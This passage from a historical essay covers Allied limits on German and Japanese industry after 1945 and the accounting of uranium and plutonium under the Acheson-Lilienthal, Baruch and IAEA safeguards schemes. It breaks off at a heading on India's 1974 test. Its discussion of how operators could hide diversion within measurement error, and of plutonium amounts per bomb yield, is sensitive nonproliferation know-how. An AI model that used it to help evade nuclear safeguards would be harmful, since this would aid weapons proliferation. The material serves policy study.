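The steel ceiling may have been too low even for the civilian economy it was supposed to support. When Britain and the United States revised the plan for their zones, they called the old steel level "clearly insufficient" for the original plan's own targets (*Revised Plan for Level of Industry in the Anglo-American Zones*, 1947, printed in German History in Documents and Images). They were arguing for a higher limit, so they had an interest in finding the old one too low. But the course of the bargaining makes their criticism plausible. Clay had cut his figure by a quarter to reach agreement, and nothing in the record suggests that he had concluded Germany needed that much less steel.

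### From steel to tanks

A rough sum shows how many tanks the ceiling might have allowed. If Germany had diverted 5% of its permitted steel output, it would have had

5,800,000 tons × 0.05 = 290,000 tons.

A Panther, one of Germany's main wartime tanks, weighed about 45 tons. The diverted steel, a twentieth of the permitted amount, therefore equalled the weight of some 6,400 Panthers. That is about 80% of the roughly 8,000 tanks Germany built in 1944, one of its highest years of arms production in the war. Including assault guns and similar types, Germany built around 19,000 armoured vehicles that year.

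The calculation leaves out the metal that factories lose as scrap when they roll, cut and machine steel. If a ton of finished tank took two tons of ingots, the total would fall to 3,200 tanks. The calculation also assumes that Germany had the plate mills, engine works and skilled workers to use the steel, and that all of it went into tanks. An army would also need steel for shells, guns, lorries, railways and fortifications.

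The number of tanks Germany could have built depended more on the share of steel given to tanks than on the ceiling. At 45 tons each, 8,000 tanks weigh 360,000 tons, only about 1.4% of the 25 million tons of capacity that Clay mentioned. Under the ceiling, the same 1.4% would have been enough for about 1,900 tanks, and 5% would have been enough for 6,400. To limit Germany to 1,000 tanks at the 5% share, the Allies would have needed a ceiling of 900,000 tons, less than a third of the lowest figure reportedly proposed.

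The ceiling would have mattered more in a long war. Ammunition, replacement vehicles and repairs to bombed railways all take steel, and Germany could not have supplied them for years from 5.8 million tons while also maintaining its civilian economy. Clay's remark about the size of a future war was fair, because a tonnage limit could restrict total mobilisation, but the limit was a poor guide to how many of any one weapon Germany could build.

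At Potsdam, the Soviet delegation proposed using weight to measure the industrial equipment taken as reparations. The State Department's *United States Delegation Working Paper* (1945) objected that weight could not represent the military importance of machinery. A ceiling on steel tonnage has the same defect, because it counts a ton of rails the same as a ton of armour plate. Clay therefore told the other powers that the Allies would also control the types of steel, ban certain alloys and limit the size of forges and plate-rolling mills.

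### Narrower inputs

The bans on particular materials and machines were meant to restrict weapons more directly. Aluminium and magnesium were the main metals in aircraft, and Germany was not allowed an aircraft industry. Concentrated hydrogen peroxide had an even more direct link to weapons, because German engineers had used it in rocket aircraft and to drive the fuel pumps of the V-2 missile. These bans did relatively little harm to civilians, and metalworkers could still use scrap aluminium and a small quantity of imported magnesium.

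Factories need heavy machine tools to cut large parts, including gun barrels and turret rings, though the tools themselves do not go into a tank or a gun. A country short of them would be slow to build new arms works, which may explain why the plan cut this industry more deeply than any other in the table. But the limit applied to the production of new tools and did not remove machines from the workshops Germany would keep.

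Germany had little oil of its own and had made most of its aviation fuel from coal, so closing the synthetic fuel plants would leave its armed forces dependent on imports that an enemy could stop. In September 1944 a State Department paper, reprinted by Teaching American History, had recommended making Germany too dependent on foreign trade to return to war production by itself. A fuel stockpile could make Germany less vulnerable to a cutoff, so a ban on synthetic fuel also needed limits on storage.

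Ball bearings and ammonia were the banned goods hardest to separate from civilian life. Almost every vehicle and industrial machine needs bearings, and the raids on Schweinfurt had shown how well German managers could economise on them. Ammonia goes into explosives and fertiliser, so a shortage would have reduced harvests in a country that already imported food. The planners accepted that harm only in principle, since both industries could continue until imports were available. Germany was therefore likely to go on making these two goods longer than any others on the banned list.

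Some American officials thought the Allies needed only a few narrow limits. The Governmental Affairs Institute reports that in October 1945 the military government's industry staff proposed to ban magnesium, limit steel ingots and machine tools, and control stockpiles of strategic materials. They would have left German industry free apart from these limits and those Potsdam required. They argued that the Allies had already destroyed Germany's direct means of making war, and that a poor, unstable Germany would itself threaten peace. Their list would have been easier to police and less harmful to civilians. But it relied on the Allies continuing to enforce it, and the Treasury had been unwilling to assume they would.

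### Steel as a measure of power

Political scientists later used steel to compare the power of states. In the 1960s J. David Singer founded the Correlates of War project, which produced the Composite Index of National Capability. The index averages a country's share of six world totals: iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending, military personnel, total population and urban population. A country whose share of world steel fell from 12% to 6% would lose one percentage point on the index, if nothing else changed.

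Michael Beckley, in *The Power of Nations* (2018), criticises such measures because they count a country's gross resources without subtracting what it must spend to feed, police and protect its people. Beckley notes that this index has ranked China as the world's most powerful country since 1996 and ranks Israel as one of the weakest in the Middle East. As a rough measure of net resources, Beckley proposes multiplying a country's gross domestic product (GDP) by its GDP per person, so that a large, poor population no longer counts only as a strength.

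The 1946 planners tried to measure something like Beckley's net resources. They estimated how much steel German civilians needed and counted the rest as war potential, rather than comparing Germany's steel with the world total. This was Sokolovsky's argument at its simplest. But the planners treated civilian needs as fixed. Even under a ceiling that left no surplus in peacetime, a future government could divert steel from civilians to the military, as the wartime government had.

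## How the limits on German and Japanese industry were enforced, raised and ended, 1946–1955

German steel mills could not reach the ceiling of 5.8 million tons that the four powers set in March 1946, so it did not limit output. The *Statistical Quarterly Report* (1948) of the Amt für Stahl und Eisen, the German steel office for the British and American zones, puts production in those zones, which included the Ruhr, at 2.5 million tons in 1946 and just under 3 million in 1947. Ore was plentiful. At the end of 1947, works in the British zone held about 4 million tons of ore and other iron-bearing material, more than ten months' consumption. But coal was scarce, because German mines produced far less than before the war, the Allies exported part of the output, and damaged railways struggled to deliver the rest.

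| Period | Steel made (million tons) | Ceiling (million tons a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 2.5 in the British and US zones | 5.8 for all Germany |
| 1947 | 3.0 in the British and US zones | 5.8 for all Germany, then 10.7 for the two zones from August |
| January–March 1948, at an annual rate | 3.8 in the British and US zones | 10.7 for the two zones |
| 1949 | about 9.2 in West Germany | 11.1 for the three western zones from April |
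| 1950 | about 12.1 in West Germany | 11.1, with exceptions from September |
| 1951 | about 13.5 in West Germany | 11.1, plus steel for Western defence |
| 1953 | about 15.4 in West Germany | none |

Output passed the ceiling in 1950, but by then the governments that had set the ceiling wanted the steel.

### The revision of August 1947

Britain and the United States merged their zones economically in January 1947 and paid for much of the food that the merged area, the Bizone, had to import. That spring in Moscow, the four powers failed to agree on running Germany as a single economy, and the British and American governments told their officials to rework the 1946 plan. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, denied that this broke an Allied agreement. He argued in Parliament in July that Britain had accepted the plan only on condition that Germany became one economic unit (Hansard).

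The new plan, which German History in Documents and Images reprints, allowed the Bizone alone 10.7 million tons of steel a year. Its planners first estimated that the Bizone would need to import at least $2 billion of goods a year, more than half of it food, seed and fertiliser. In 1936 the same area had exported about $1.75 billion of goods at 1947 prices, so it would have to export around 15% more to pay for these imports. Two-thirds of the 1936 exports had been metals, machinery and chemicals, the industries that the 1946 plan had cut hardest.

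The planners considered leaving those industries restricted and exporting more textiles, ceramics and consumer goods instead. They calculated that exports from the unrestricted industries would have to rise by about 90%, which they called "obviously impracticable". The plan's round figures suggest a rise of only about 45%, if unrestricted goods made up a third of exports and had to cover a 15% increase in the total. The planners may have reached the higher figure by assuming that coal exports could not grow, or that the restricted industries would sell less than in 1936. But even 45% would have been a lot to expect from textile mills and potteries in a ruined country, so they were probably right that the option was impracticable.

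The plan raised the other limits to match. The Bizone could make 160,000 cars a year instead of 40,000, and machine tools worth 170 million reichsmarks, when the old plan had allowed 74 million for the whole of Germany. Total capacity would return to roughly its 1936 level, but refugees had increased the population. Planners expected 42 to 44 million people in the Bizone by 1952, so capacity per person would be about 75% of the 1936 level.

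The mills were not close to reaching even the old limit in 1947. Clay hoped to reach the new one after the third year, according to the Northern Advocate's *Big Lift Planned For German Industry* (1947). The new levels affected reparations sooner, reducing the share of the Bizone's heavy-machinery capacity that the Allies would remove from 60% to 35%.

France objected to the British and American plan at talks in London that August, recorded in German History in Documents and Images' *The Western Allies on the Desired Level of Industry in their Zones* (1947). French delegates questioned the figures for machine tools and basic chemicals. They also wanted a guarantee that Germany would not recover ahead of its neighbours, and a larger share of the Ruhr's coke, which French steelmakers needed. A low ceiling on German steel would therefore help France commercially as well as militarily, because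 coke not burned in Ruhr furnaces could go to Lorraine. Britain and the United States agreed to discuss coke but published their plan the next day without resolving the French objections.

The allocation of coal also limited German industry. Under an agreement of 28 April 1949, the powers created an International Authority for the Ruhr, which divided the region's coal, coke and steel between German consumers and export (CVCE, *Agreement for an International Authority for the Ruhr*, 1949). In the late 1940s, coal allocation probably restrained German steelmaking more than the steel ceiling did, because furnaces permitted to run still needed coke.

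### Dismantling

In October 1947 the British and American authorities published a list of 682 plants they intended to remove from the Bizone. German workers and politicians protested, and American officials increasingly disliked taking equipment from a country they were also paying to rebuild. In 1961 the political scientist Frederick Gareau counted 706 plants in western Germany from which the Allies had taken equipment by the end of the programme, and he put the loss of steel capacity at 6.7 million tons a year.

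The dismantling programme shrank most in November 1949, when the three western High Commissioners, who had replaced the military governors, reached an agreement with Konrad Adenauer, the first West German chancellor. *The Petersberg Agreement* (1949), reproduced in German History in Documents and Images, spared 11 synthetic oil and rubber plants and seven large steelworks, and stopped all dismantling in Berlin. In return, Adenauer's government promised to join the Ruhr Authority, cooperate with Allied inspectors and prevent the return of any armed forces. The steel ceiling stayed at 11.1 million tons, the level the three powers had set that April when they brought in the French zone.

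Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, had resisted sparing the steelworks. He told his British and American colleagues that his political career would end if they also spared the works at Salzgitter, which the Nazi state had built and run with forced labour, some of it French. They agreed not to spare Salzgitter. Schuman also wanted a special legal regime for the seven reprieved works, but the others thought it unworkable. The U.S. Department of State's *The Secretary of State to the President and the Acting Secretary* (1949) records the compromise. If German output exceeded the ceiling, the High Commissioners would act at once against those seven plants. They would also refuse, except in special cases, to license new equipment while the industry could already make more than its permitted tonnage.

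The second rule addressed the underlying problem that dismantling had never brought capacity down to the limit. In early 1951 British officials estimated West German capacity at about 14 million tons, so the industry could exceed its limit of 11.1 million tons by a quarter without building new furnaces if it had enough coal. When output passed the limit in 1950, the Allies relaxed the rule.

### The Military Security Board

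The inspectors whom Adenauer promised to help belonged to the Military Security Board, which the three western powers agreed to create at a London conference in 1948. Its American commissioner, Major General James Hodges, argued in the Office of Military Government for Germany's *Information Bulletin* (1949) that the Treaty of Versailles had been so elaborate that Germans took whatever it did not forbid as permitted, and so loosely drafted that its French and English texts differed. The Board would work from clearer laws, and its inspectors could enter a plant without notice.

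The Board was small. Hodges reported in the Office of the US High Commissioner for Germany's *Information Bulletin* (1950) that each of the three national staffs had about 50 professionals and 35 administrators, or about 255 people in all, less than a fifth of the number who disarmed Germany after 1919. They monitored more than 1,000 industrial plants and 1,600 laboratories and institutes. German federal and state governments did the first round of checks, and Allied commissioners in each state did the second. The Board analysed production statistics, ran its own spot checks and reported its findings, but it could not prosecute anyone. Its scientists also read German journals because they expected dangerous research to appear in print well before it produced a weapon.

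Hodges considered steel output fairly easy to check. The Board knew how many mills there were and roughly what each could make. No firm could secretly build another, and inspectors would notice if a mill added a shift. Plant capacity was harder to check, because one more machine in a ball-bearing factory might go unnoticed, whereas a warship would stand out in a German fleet of fishing boats and small freighters. Chemicals were harder still, because industrial explosives used many of the same ingredients as plastics and dyes, and there was a profitable market for them.

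Hodges reported few violations of the law on prohibited goods. He was judging his own organisation after little more than a year, and the Board admitted that it could not cover its plants in detail. But Allied troops occupied the whole country, an advantage that the inspectors of the 1920s had lacked for most of their time in Germany. West Germany also had no army to receive hidden weapons, and its government wanted concessions that a scandal would have put at risk.

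### Steel for Western defence

By 1949 the Allies were combining the steel ceiling with narrower controls. According to the Oil and Gas Journal's *Future of German Synthetics Industry* (1949), their agreement that April on prohibited and limited industries banned both synthetic rubber and oil made from coal, and limited styrene, a chemical used in synthetic rubber, to 20,000 tons a year.

After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, Western governments began to rearm. In September the British, French and American foreign ministers allowed the High Commission to let German steel output rise, so that exports and defence orders would not reduce the amount left for German consumers. They also ordered a review of all the controls. In *German Industrial Controls*, a Foreign Office memorandum of March 1951, British officials favoured a substantial relaxation because the Soviet Union had replaced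 Germany as the potential aggressor and the Allies were drawing West Germany into the Western system. They proposed abolishing the limit on steel production.

The officials did not want to abolish the limit on steel capacity. They thought it prudent not to enlarge factories that the Red Army might capture and use if it overran West Germany early in a war. The cap was meant to guard against Germany, but it could also guard against the Soviet Union, and it remained after the fear of Germany had faded.

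Six months of negotiation produced less than Britain or the United States had hoped, largely because France would not agree to relax the limits further until it knew what part Germany would play in Western defence. His Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement Concerning Industrial Controls* (1951), signed in April, kept the steel limit at 11.1 million tons, but a second paragraph required the High Commission to allow steel outside the limit wherever this would "facilitate the defence effort". The only firm limit left was on capacity, which companies could not expand without a licence.

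The agreement was more exact about components. It banned hydrogen peroxide at 37% strength or above, whereas the 1946 plan had allowed up to 50%. Manufacturers could freely make approved radio valves of up to 50 watts and 250 megacycles, but not magnetrons, which generate the microwaves in a radar set, or germanium and silicon rectifiers that worked at radio frequencies. The Allies meanwhile lifted the limits on aluminium, synthetic ammonia and civilian machine tools. They had stopped trying to limit Germany's general industrial strength and were restricting the items that an armed force would find hardest to do without.

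### Japan

The Allies planned deeper cuts for Japan than for Germany but carried out fewer of them. Pauley (1945) sent General Douglas MacArthur, the occupation's commander, a list of plants to remove (*Mr. Edwin W. Pauley, Personal Representative of the President on Reparations*). Japan admitted to having more than 11 million tons of steel capacity. Pauley proposed leaving it 2.5 million, on the grounds that it had produced 2.3 million tons in 1930. Japan would have kept at most 23% of its capacity, while the 1946 plan for Germany kept steel capacity at 39% of pre-war production. Pauley also wanted to remove half of Japan's machine-tool industry and coal-fired power stations, the equipment of 20 shipyards, every ball-bearing plant, and some 220,000 machine tools from aircraft factories.

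His final report, in November 1946, lowered the steel figure to 2.225 million tons and would have made Japan import a million tons of pig iron a year from territories it once ruled, according to a press account headed *Carving Up Jap Industry*. Japan's neighbours could then have stopped its steelworks by withholding iron.

The Far Eastern Commission, the body of 11 Allied governments that made policy for Japan, adopted Pauley's approach as an interim programme in May 1946. The following January it defined Japan's peaceful needs as the standard of living of 1930–34. It got little further. Ohno's *United States Policy on Japanese War Reparations, 1945-1951* describes how each claimant pressed for the largest share it could get. The Soviet Union insisted that the plant it had taken from Manchuria was war booty and should not count against its share, and vetoed the American proposal. In April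 1947 Washington used its power to issue interim orders and released 30% of the designated equipment. Half went to China and the rest in equal parts to the Philippines, the Netherlands and Britain, the last two for their Asian territories.

While the limits remained unsettled, Japanese owners saw no reason to maintain machinery that the Allies might ship abroad, and much of it deteriorated. The uncertainty discouraged investment in far more factories than the Allies would ever have emptied.

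American aims were changing too. MacArthur warned in March 1947 that the state of Japan's economy was close to wrecking the occupation, and that the Allies would have to support the country or let millions starve. George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, expected the communists to win in China. He called Japan the "sole great potential military-industrial arsenal of the Far East". Pauley had favored dismantling Japanese industry because of that potential, but Kennan concluded that the United States should rebuild it and keep Japan friendly.

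In 1948 two missions of businessmen made the economic case for scaling back reparations from Japan. Clifford Strike's engineers advised Washington to drop the reparations policy and rebuild industries such as steel beyond their wartime peak, according to the newspaper article *Japanese Industry and Reparations*. The Levin Chronicle's *Startling Recommendations By American Experts* (1948) described the Far Eastern Commission as unlikely to agree, because China had a veto and stood to receive the most equipment. That spring, a committee under the banker Percy Johnston recommended removing even less plant than Strike had. At 1939 prices, Pauley's programme would have removed plant worth about 2.5 billion yen, Strike's about 1.6 billion and Johnston's about 0.66 billion. Arsenals and other war plant made up most of the two later lists.

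In May 1949 the United States stopped the removals altogether. In a note to the Australian government, the United States Embassy (1949) in Canberra said that Japan had no resources beyond its peaceful needs, and that American taxpayers, who were covering Japan's deficits, would end up paying for whatever the Allies took away. The United States still wanted Japan to scrap or convert its war plant, but it rejected any limit on peaceful industry. The Philippine delegate, Carlos Romulo, protested that Washington was reviving Japan's ability to wage war (*Reparations by Japan*), and a British minister told Parliament that his government had not been consulted (Hansard's *Japan Reparations*).

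Japan made about 0.6 million tons of steel in 1946 and about 3.1 million in 1949, passing Pauley's figure in the same year that the United States rejected it. The peace treaty of 1951 set no industrial limits, and Japan's security came to depend on its constitution's renunciation of war and on American forces.

### Joint control and named weapons

France wanted something in return for giving up the German ceiling. In May 1950 Schuman proposed placing French and German coal and steel under one authority, and in April 1951 six countries signed a treaty for a European Coal and Steel Community. According to the Foreign Office memorandum, American officials wanted to lift the limits on German steel as soon as they could do so without endangering Schuman's plan, and the French seemed ready to agree once the members had ratified it. The treaty took effect in July 1952, and the Allies dropped the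 ceiling.

The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community could require firms to report their output and investment, and could fine those that refused. It could also set production quotas in a severe glut and help allocate supplies in a shortage. These powers covered French and Belgian mills as well as German ones. German ministers could defend them at home more easily than a limit imposed by the occupiers, and French officials could keep monitoring German investment plans. But the High Authority had no mandate to keep Germany weak. German steel output kept growing and reached about 21 million tons in 1955, nearly twice the old ceiling.

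The Western governments set military limits separately. After the French parliament rejected a plan for a joint European army, they signed the Paris Agreements in October 1954. When these took effect the following May, the occupation ended and West Germany joined NATO. Adenauer promised that West Germany would not make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. The agreements also barred it from making long-range missiles, strategic bombers and larger warships, though the council of the new Western European Union could relax this list by a two-thirds vote. The definition of chemical weapons excluded materials in amounts that met peaceful civilian needs, and steel was not on the list.

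An Agency for the Control of Armaments checked members' reports and inspected factories and depots on the European mainland. Its powers were weaker than they appeared, because the members never finished ratifying a convention on the rights of private firms and inspectors could enter private plants only by arrangement. France also later kept the agency from checking its nuclear weapons. West Germany's allies relied more on NATO's command of West German forces than on the agency.

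### What the ceilings cost and what they bought

Steel production in western Germany stayed below the limit until 1950, so the steel figures do not support the common judgement that the ceilings reduced civilian output too much to last. Dismantling also left most of the region's industry in place. The economic historian Werner Abelshauser, using estimates by Rolf Krengel, finds that the stock of industrial plant was still about 11% larger in 1948 than in 1936, because wartime investment had exceeded the bomb damage. War damage destroyed about 17% of the 1936 stock, while dismantling removed 4.4% and the return of looted equipment 2.4%. On these numbers, problems with coal and transport and a worthless currency delayed recovery more than the Allied limits did. The averages miss some of the harm, such as a works that stood idle because one mill was missing, or repairs that an owner put off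 for fear of losing the plant.

Governments relaxed the limits because of the costs they expected to bear themselves. Britain and the United States were feeding the Bizone in 1947, and could see that Germany would never earn enough to feed itself if its industry were held to the 1946 levels. The US government reached the same conclusion about Japan. Limiting a rival's industry costs a government little when the rival bears the loss, but Germany and Japan had come to depend on the governments limiting them.

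A second view holds that occupation and alliance made the ceilings unnecessary, and the order of events favours it. The Allies raised or loosened the German limits after the Moscow talks failed, after West Germany acquired an elected government, and after war broke out in Korea. None of these changes followed a German breach. The excess steel of 1950 is weak evidence of one, because the Allies had agreed to allow additional output before the year was over and did not close the seven plants they had singled out for closure. Occupation also protected the Allies better than a tonnage limit could, because additional steel could not quickly become military power while Germany had no army, aircraft industry or tank factories.

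The ban on forces and weapons deserves most of the credit for the ten years of safety before West Germany formed armed forces in 1955. The steel ceiling could have restrained output for only a few months, between the recovery of the mills in early 1950 and the relaxation of the ceiling that September. It was more useful in diplomacy. France was the weakest of the three western occupiers and could not have kept German industry down for long against American wishes. But while the limits lasted, French consent to lifting them had value, and Schuman used it to help secure a permanent say for France in the management of the Ruhr.

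## Accounting for uranium and plutonium, 1946–1997

In March 1946, the same month the Allies capped German steel, five consultants to the US State Department proposed controlling the atomic bomb through its raw material. They had a much better proxy than steel, because no state can build a nuclear weapon without fissile material, in practice uranium-235 or plutonium. When a neutron splits an atom of either, the atom releases more neutrons, which split other atoms in a chain reaction.

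Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues observed in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) that uranium is the only substance found in nature in any quantity that can sustain a chain reaction. They wrote that control would be vastly harder if scientists could get atomic energy from clay or iron. A state could use thorium to make fissile material, but only if it already had a fair amount of uranium. Neither metal had much commercial use in 1946, so controlling them would place little burden on civilians.

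The consultants did not expect anyone to reproduce the fusion reactions of the sun in the foreseeable future, but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb six years later. A hydrogen bomb still needs a fission explosion to ignite it, so the largest advance in weapon design since 1945 left uranium and plutonium as necessary as before.

Fissile material is also hard to make. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and weapon designers want more than 90%. The rest is almost all uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so an enrichment plant must separate the two by their slight difference in mass. Plutonium barely exists in nature. A reactor makes it by irradiating uranium, and a reprocessing plant dissolves the intensely radioactive spent fuel to extract it. Either route produces a few kilograms of metal that an inspector can weigh and identify by its radiation.

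### The argument against relying on inspection

The consultants' report is better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Dean Acheson, the State Department official who oversaw the work, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the group. The five consultants began by trying to design an inspection system but concluded unanimously that inspection alone would fail.

The main difficulty was that peaceful and military nuclear programmes share most of their steps. If states ran their own reactors and enrichment plants and promised only not to make bombs, inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine onward, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. One enrichment plant of the type at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, would need an estimated 300 inspectors, more than the entire staff of the Military Security Board in West Germany. The inspectors would have to question people as well as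 read instruments, and keep track of where scientists worked.

The consultants doubted that able scientists would take such a job. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind and not know to look for new processes. And each government would suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Governments and companies could keep research, medical isotopes and some power reactors. Unlike inspectors under the Versailles clause on poison gas, the Authority's inspectors would not have to judge intentions, because it would be a violation for anyone else to open a uranium mine, whatever the ore was for. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries,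 so that no state would gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its soil.

The plan for national power reactors depended partly on "denaturing", or mixing fissile material with something that made it useless for bombs and was difficult to remove. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this technically impossible. That is fair for plutonium, but diluting uranium-235 with uranium-238 works until someone enriches the mixture again. Modern safeguards treat uranium below 20% enrichment as a much less urgent concern.

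### Why both sides refused

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented an altered version on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) kept the international authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working. Baruch estimated that a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. So even full international ownership would give other states only about a year's warning.

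Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own law, and the veto would stay.

The veto, which the two sides argued about most, mattered less than the order of the steps. If a great power broke the treaty, the others' only serious response would have been to threaten war, and they could do that without a vote. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of uranium deposits, including those in the Soviet Union. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its research and of its ore. The survey would have removed the second while the United States still had its bombs. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the United States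 before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, American officials were unwilling to give up the bomb without adequate controls because the United States was rapidly demobilising its conventional forces while Soviet troops remained in Europe.

On 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union could still block them in the Security Council, and the plan went no further. Better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said 40 years later that Stalin would never have given up the bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Zaidi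 and Dafoe also doubt that any monitoring could have satisfied Washington without Moscow seeing it as a threat to Soviet survival, which is the same trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

Some American officials thought it was safe to let the talks fail because the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, believed that Soviet ores were so poor that using them quickly would take a revolution in extraction methods. The Soviet Union did need uranium, as Groves assumed, but it got more than he expected and tested a bomb in August 1949.

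### How safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, received much weaker powers than the consultants had wanted. It owns no mines or enrichment plants. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons may run their own enrichment plants if they place all nuclear material in peaceful use under IAEA safeguards. The safeguards agreements do not cap how much material a state may hold, so Japan can own tons of plutonium as long as it can account for the material.

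The checks at a plant follow a regular cycle:

1. The state sends the IAEA the plant's design and an inventory of its nuclear material. Inspectors compare the design with the building and divide the plant into accounting areas.
2. The operator records everything that enters, leaves, or changes form in each area.
3. Usually once a year, the operator measures everything on hand. Inspectors check the books, count and weigh items, measure their radiation, and send samples to a laboratory.
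4. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container or a reactor core, and cameras record movements.
5. The IAEA compares the amount that should be present with the amount the operator measured.

The difference is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 980 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If the operator finds 515 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 5 kg. Someone may have stolen it, or it may be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly off.

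At most reactors the fuel comes in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. Enrichment, reprocessing and fuel-making plants handle gases, liquids and powders, and measurement error means their books never balance exactly. An operator who wants to steal material can hide the loss within that error, overstate how much went out as waste, or borrow material from another plant for the day of the inspection.

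The IAEA's detection goals combine an amount of nuclear material with a time. The amount is the significant quantity, which its safeguards glossary defines as roughly how much material is needed before the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The time depends on how long a well-prepared state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
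|---|---:|---:|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium compounds, such as oxide | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The times assume that the state has already built its workshops, tested them with substitute metals, and made every other part of the weapon. The IAEA aims to detect a loss of separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium within a month, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Unsafeguardable Enriching Uranium and Reprocessing Spent Fuel*. A state that had made these preparations could take metal just after an inspection and still finish the parts before the next one. Low-enriched uranium allows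 a longer warning, so negotiators with Iran later limited enrichment to lengthen its breakout time.

### Is eight kilograms too much?

Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, published by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that a bomb takes much less material than the IAEA assumes. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reprints their estimates, which include these:

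| Explosive yield | Designer's skill | Plutonium | Highly enriched uranium |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 kiloton | Low | 3 kg | 8 kg |
| 1 kiloton | High | 1 kg | 2.5 kg |
| 20 kilotons | Low | 6 kg | 16 kg |
| 20 kilotons | High | 3 kg | 5 kg |

The Nagasaki bomb had a yield of about 20 kilotons. An unskilled designer would need 6 kg of plutonium to match it. The IAEA's figure of 8 kg allows for waste in manufacture, since 6 kg would remain if a quarter of the metal ended up as scrap. The figure is therefore reasonable for a country making a first bomb of the Nagasaki type.

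But the IAEA's definition covers any nuclear explosive that a state might make, and a one-kiloton bomb could still destroy the centre of a city. Under that definition, Cochran and Paine have the stronger argument. By their figures, 8 kg of plutonium is enough for two crude one-kiloton bombs, or as many as eight with highly skilled designers. Lowering the significant quantity would make the inspectors' task harder, though, and at the largest plants they could not reliably detect the loss of even 8 kg by measurement.

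### The limits of measurement

Consider a reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about as much as Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho to separate. The IAEA expects an error of about 1% when such a plant balances its books. If the whole year's plutonium goes into one balance, the standard error is

8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg,

or ten significant quantities.

Inspectors have to decide how large a MUF should raise an alarm. If they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing is missing, and the errors follow a normal distribution, they should set the alarm at 1.645 standard errors, or 132 kg. A loss of exactly 132 kg would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. To be 95% sure of an alarm, they need the loss to be another 1.645 standard errors larger:

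(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg.

This is about 3.3 times the standard error and equals 33 significant quantities. If someone took 8 kg over the year, the chance of an alarm would rise from 5% to about 6%, so inspectors would learn almost nothing from the annual balance. To detect that loss with 95% confidence, they would need to measure the plant's plutonium to within about 0.03%.

Enrichment plants are easier to balance. The IAEA expects an error of 0.2% there, so a plant that handled 10,000 kg of uranium-235 a year would have a standard error of 20 kg. Inspectors could reliably detect a loss of about 66 kg, which is less than the significant quantity for low-enriched uranium, 75 kg of uranium-235. Their main worry is that the operator might secretly enrich uranium further, which the balance of total uranium would not reveal.

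More frequent balances help inspectors detect sudden thefts from a reprocessing plant. In one month our example plant would handle about 667 kg of plutonium. With an error of 1%, inspectors could reliably detect a loss of 22 kg in that month. But twelve tests a year, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm in 46% of years. A patient thief could also take less than 2 kg a month and still collect 22 kg in a year. Adding up the monthly results would reveal some of these slow losses, but if a scale makes the same small error every month, averaging does not remove it.

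Inspectors therefore also try to make it hard to remove plutonium without detection. They check the pipework against the design during construction, when a hidden branch is easiest to find. Once the plant operates, instruments continuously monitor the liquid in its tanks, radiation detectors monitor the exits, and inspectors may arrive at short notice. They also test the operator's instruments and take their own samples. To steal 8 kg, an operator would have to defeat several of these measures at once. This makes the system much stronger than one would judge from the 263 kg alone, but nobody can express its strength as a single detection probability, because it depends on which removal routes the inspectors have thought of.

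In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote a paper asking whether safeguards at these plants were effective. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, calls it seminal. The question mattered most for the few countries with large reprocessing plants. The two best-known failures of the period happened in other countries, and neither involved a loss too small for inspectors to measure.

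### India's test of 1974

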